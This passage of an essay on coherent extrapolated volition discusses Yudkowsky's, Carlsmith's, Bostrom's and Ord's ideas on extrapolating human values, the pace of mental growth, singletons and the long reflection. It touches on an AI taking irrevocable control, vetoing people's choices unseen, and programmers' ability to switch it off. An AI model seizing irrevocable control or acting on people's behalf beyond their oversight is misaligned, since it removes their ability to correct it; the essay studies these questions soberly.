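The AI would do this for everyone and act where the predicted wishes agree. A simple majority wouldn't be enough, since a strong, settled preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a slight, confused one among 60 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later version of the proposal, describes what most people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider every argument at its speed, and understood and controlled themselves better. Nearly everyone might then agree that they don't want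 an AI to turn them into paperclips. But a person who knew everything a superintelligence knows would have grown far more than Fred would in fifty years, so this version relies on predictions about much stranger people.

A whole population may be easier to predict than any one person. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something. Pollsters predict totals better than individual votes. But unlike an election forecast, a prediction of what humanity would have thought after fifty years that it never lived through can't be checked against a result.

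### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the outcome is, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now. He would readily accept a short-distance wish after an explanation, would need long education and argument before a medium-distance wish seemed obvious, and couldn't understand a long-distance wish at all.

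Yudkowsky's notion of distance could describe a good pace of growth, though he doesn't use it for that. A woman might grow slowly enough that her wishes next year are always a short distance from her wishes now, so she would never be baffled by her own plans. But short distances add up, so her values could still drift over several centuries.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to discount the recommendations of people's remote future selves more than their warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that these future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now grasp. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This rule suits irreversible upgrades. If a person's future self would be horrified by an upgrade, that could be a reason to prevent it, even if her enthusiasm wouldn't be a reason to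 impose it.

If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky changed his mind about some details and decided that the first version of the AI should mainly work out what system people would want, and that they might choose to replace it altogether.

### The same lessons in a different order

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the problem that a person's final values may depend on the order in which she learns things. One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, and such a book could make the order matter.

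Ines divides 100 points between her own life and the lives of strangers, giving 50 to each. She is going to read a novel and spend a year working in a refugee camp. The novel can move 20 points from strangers to her own life, but only while strangers have fewer than 60, because above that she finds it repellent. The camp can move 20 points from her own life to strangers, but only while they have more than 40, because below that she just counts the days until she can leave.

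| Order | Points for strangers halfway through | Points for strangers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Camp, then novel | 70 | 70 |
| Novel, then camp | 30 | 30 |
| A quarter of each in turn, camp first | 50 | 50 |
| A quarter of each in turn, novel first | 50 | 50 |

In every row, Ines has read the whole novel and worked the whole year, so more of the same information can't settle which result is right. The generous Ines and the selfish Ines might each be glad things happened in the order they did.

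Taking the lessons a quarter at a time removes the difference, because neither gets far enough ahead to block the other. This is a reason to grow slowly, if the person mixes her influences as she goes. But somebody still has to choose the schedule, and an even split isn't correct just because it is in the middle.

In CEV, the disagreement between the possible versions of Ines would count as spread. The AI would leave the question for her to decide, and act only on what those versions had in common.

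Learning can also change what people want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who hopes to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He wants to know whether a large enough random grid could end up with every cell off. His education gave him new goals, not only better ways to reach the hunter's, and a different education would have given him different interests.

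A commenter on the forum post *CEV* argues that agreement becomes harder to find the further an AI extrapolates, and would rather extrapolate from what people agree on now. But this could preserve mistakes that people would have outgrown. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, an AI that started from existing agreement might build slavery into all its later extrapolations.

Yudkowsky would accept an AI that tried a second order if the first produced no agreement, and gave up if that failed too. He opposed searching through many versions for a welcome answer, which he compared to gerrymandering. He also had a reason to expect some agreement. The wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

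### Does the grown-up self have authority?

Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He imagines himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls this version galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons no human can follow. The ordinary Joe is drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake.

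If Joe went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, he would agree with galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with a brainwasher if the brainwashing worked, so his agreement doesn't show that he has learned anything.

We therefore need some way to tell good processes from bad ones. Carlsmith finds that facts alone can't do this, because someone with complete information still has to decide, for instance, how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. A person's present opinions about how to reflect may not settle the matter either, since she may be torn about them or mistaken. To work out which process her ideal self would choose, she must already know which process produces that self.

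Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop. If he trusts what ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years, he can ask why he shouldn't wait for a hundred copies to think for a billion years.

The problem would be less serious if most reasonable processes led to similar values. Carlsmith thinks this is possible to some extent, since few of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that all human values would converge after reflection. Even if they did, agreement among incomprehensible future selves wouldn't give Ines a reason she could understand.

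Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self can settle what he should value unless he chooses to let it. That seems right about galaxy Joe, but it matters little in the case of Fred's diamond, because the better-informed Fred wants the same thing as the real Fred and knows where it is. A predicted self deserves the most trust when it corrects a factual mistake, and less as it begins to want different things from the real person.

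Yudkowsky also denies that CEV has moral authority. If its output conflicted with his opinions, he would feel no obligation to change them. He wanted it to provide emergency first aid while people made up their own minds, and Carlsmith's argument only slightly weakens the case for that limited use. It is a much stronger objection to the idea that an AI could learn humanity's final values from a prediction.

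### Who sets the speed?

Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". As people's decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection, their direct votes would replace the AI's predictions. He gave no timetable, but he advised humanity to "Take it sloooow".

Some people would ignore this advice. Commenting on *Amputation of Destiny*, the reader who expected somebody to choose a "really really fast" rate thought a safe AI would barely postpone the problem. The AI might avoid making human effort pointless, but it would also help one impatient person become its equal, and she might be less considerate. The reader suggested that CEV could include a common limit, but found it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for it.

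Suppose most people's intelligence grows by 1 per cent a year and one woman's grows by 10 per cent. After a century, theirs has grown 2.7-fold and hers nearly 14,000-fold. If a rule prevented anyone from becoming more than twice as intelligent as most people, she would reach the limit in about eight years. After that, her intelligence could grow by no more than 1 per cent a year.

This rule is hard to defend if it only protects other people's pride, but more reasonable if it protects them from power they couldn't resist, as a speed limit protects pedestrians. A society could instead let her mind grow freely and restrict only what she did to others. But enforcing that restriction would take someone at least as capable as she was, so everyone else would have to keep relying on the AI.

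People could also form separate communities that grew at different speeds, so that each person's neighbours had chosen a similar pace. But families might have to split up, and children would begin life at a speed their parents had chosen. Someone would also have to stop the fast communities from interfering with the slow ones.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments about CEV supports starting with a common speed limit. When he considered letting an AI follow each individual's predicted wishes separately, he objected that people could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back. Similarly, people could raise a speed limit later, but they couldn't shrink a woman who had already grown 14,000-fold without wronging her. The impatient woman would lose some years of faster growth, but if the AI could keep her healthy until the limit rose, she could still enjoy it then.

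Infants are a difficult case for individual choice, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. Yudkowsky feared that an AI following only the infant's wishes might turn her into an enormously intelligent infant. He suggested that future people might require everyone to reach a certain maturity before choosing a direction, much as a six-year-old might have to grow to eighteen first. A libertarian reader disliked giving the majority this kind of power over individuals, and Yudkowsky admitted that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct.

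### When competition sets the pace

People may be unable to choose how fast they grow if they must keep up with others. In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom imagined uploaded minds competing for resources. Minds that spent time on humour, love and art might lose ground to those that only worked. Some might hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs until nobody was conscious any more.

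A small difference in growth would be enough for one group to end up with almost all the resources. Suppose 1 per cent of a population do nothing but work and increase their resources by 2 per cent a year, while the others live more pleasantly and increase theirs by 1 per cent. The workers will own half of all resources after about 470 years and 99.5 per cent after a thousand.

The others get richer throughout, so they may not mind. They would have to speed up only if the workers could take what they had, or if both groups were competing for something limited, such as unclaimed stars. In his 2025 talk "Can Goodness Compete?", Carlsmith asked whether good values could survive this kind of competition after people build very powerful AI.

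A single authority with power over everyone could stop the race. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, calls such an authority a singleton. He argues that a good one would solve certain coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve, but that a singleton could also be bad or neutral. An AI that enforced one speed limit everywhere would be a singleton. People who preferred to grow slowly would no longer have to fear competitors, but they would have no protection if the AI went wrong.

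### Reflecting before irreversible choices

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), recommends that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then take the time to work out what future it wants. He and the philosopher William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. It resembles CEV, except that real people do the thinking. Ord thinks the delay would lose us little. He estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe beyond our reach each year, so a thousand years of reflection would lose one part in five million.

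Hanson objected in 2021 that billions of small decisions add up to changes that nobody can practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics.

Mental growth makes the plan harder still, because people may need to upgrade their minds during the reflection to answer the questions they have set themselves, and the upgrades may change the values they use to answer them. They could allow upgrades they knew how to reverse and postpone the rest, but a person might refuse to go back once she had changed.

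*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, gives a reason not to leave everything to a later, wiser generation. Some agreements to share power, and some reforms of slow institutions, may be possible only before AI begins to improve extremely fast. A group that already has an overwhelming lead has much less reason to bargain, and if it took control first, it could decide whether anyone else got to reflect. Forethought suggests spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

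### Would people still be the authors of their lives?

One of Yudkowsky's readers, Samantha Atkins, worried that a CEV-based AI would be an alien gift, and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky answered that humans would have built the AI for this purpose, so in an abstract sense humanity would be solving its own problems. That is little comfort to someone who had no part in building it, because other people would have solved her problems for her.

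How much a person still directs her own life depends on how the AI helps her. If the AI predicted the values Ines would have in fifty years and put them straight into her brain, she would have those values without the experiences that would have led her to them, and so would fail Fischer's test.

Even telling her the prediction might interfere with her growth. If the AI said that she would lose interest in music in forty years, she might give it up early because the AI was usually right, or cling to it to prove the AI wrong. Yudkowsky thought a CEV-based AI should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning. Otherwise they might stop inventing their own philosophies, and the AI would find that their predicted selves could answer questions only by asking an AI.

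But if the AI blocked an upgrade and said nothing, Ines couldn't learn from its decision or challenge it. Yudkowsky's solution was a small set of general rules that everyone could understand, working more like laws of nature than orders. For example, a rule might prevent her from making any change she couldn't undo within a year. She could then plan her growth around that rule, as people now plan their lives around ageing.

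Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted future before anyone put the AI irrevocably in charge, and could only approve or reject it. He worried about giving the past a veto, because people from 1800, including many who opposed slavery, would have been horrified by the year 2000. He would let the programmers switch the AI off before its control became irrevocable, but not steer it.

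Guided growth could use a similar division, with Ines choosing the direction and the AI able only to veto her choice. She would stay in charge as long as the AI rarely used its veto. If it blocked nine of her ten options, the AI would have chosen for her.
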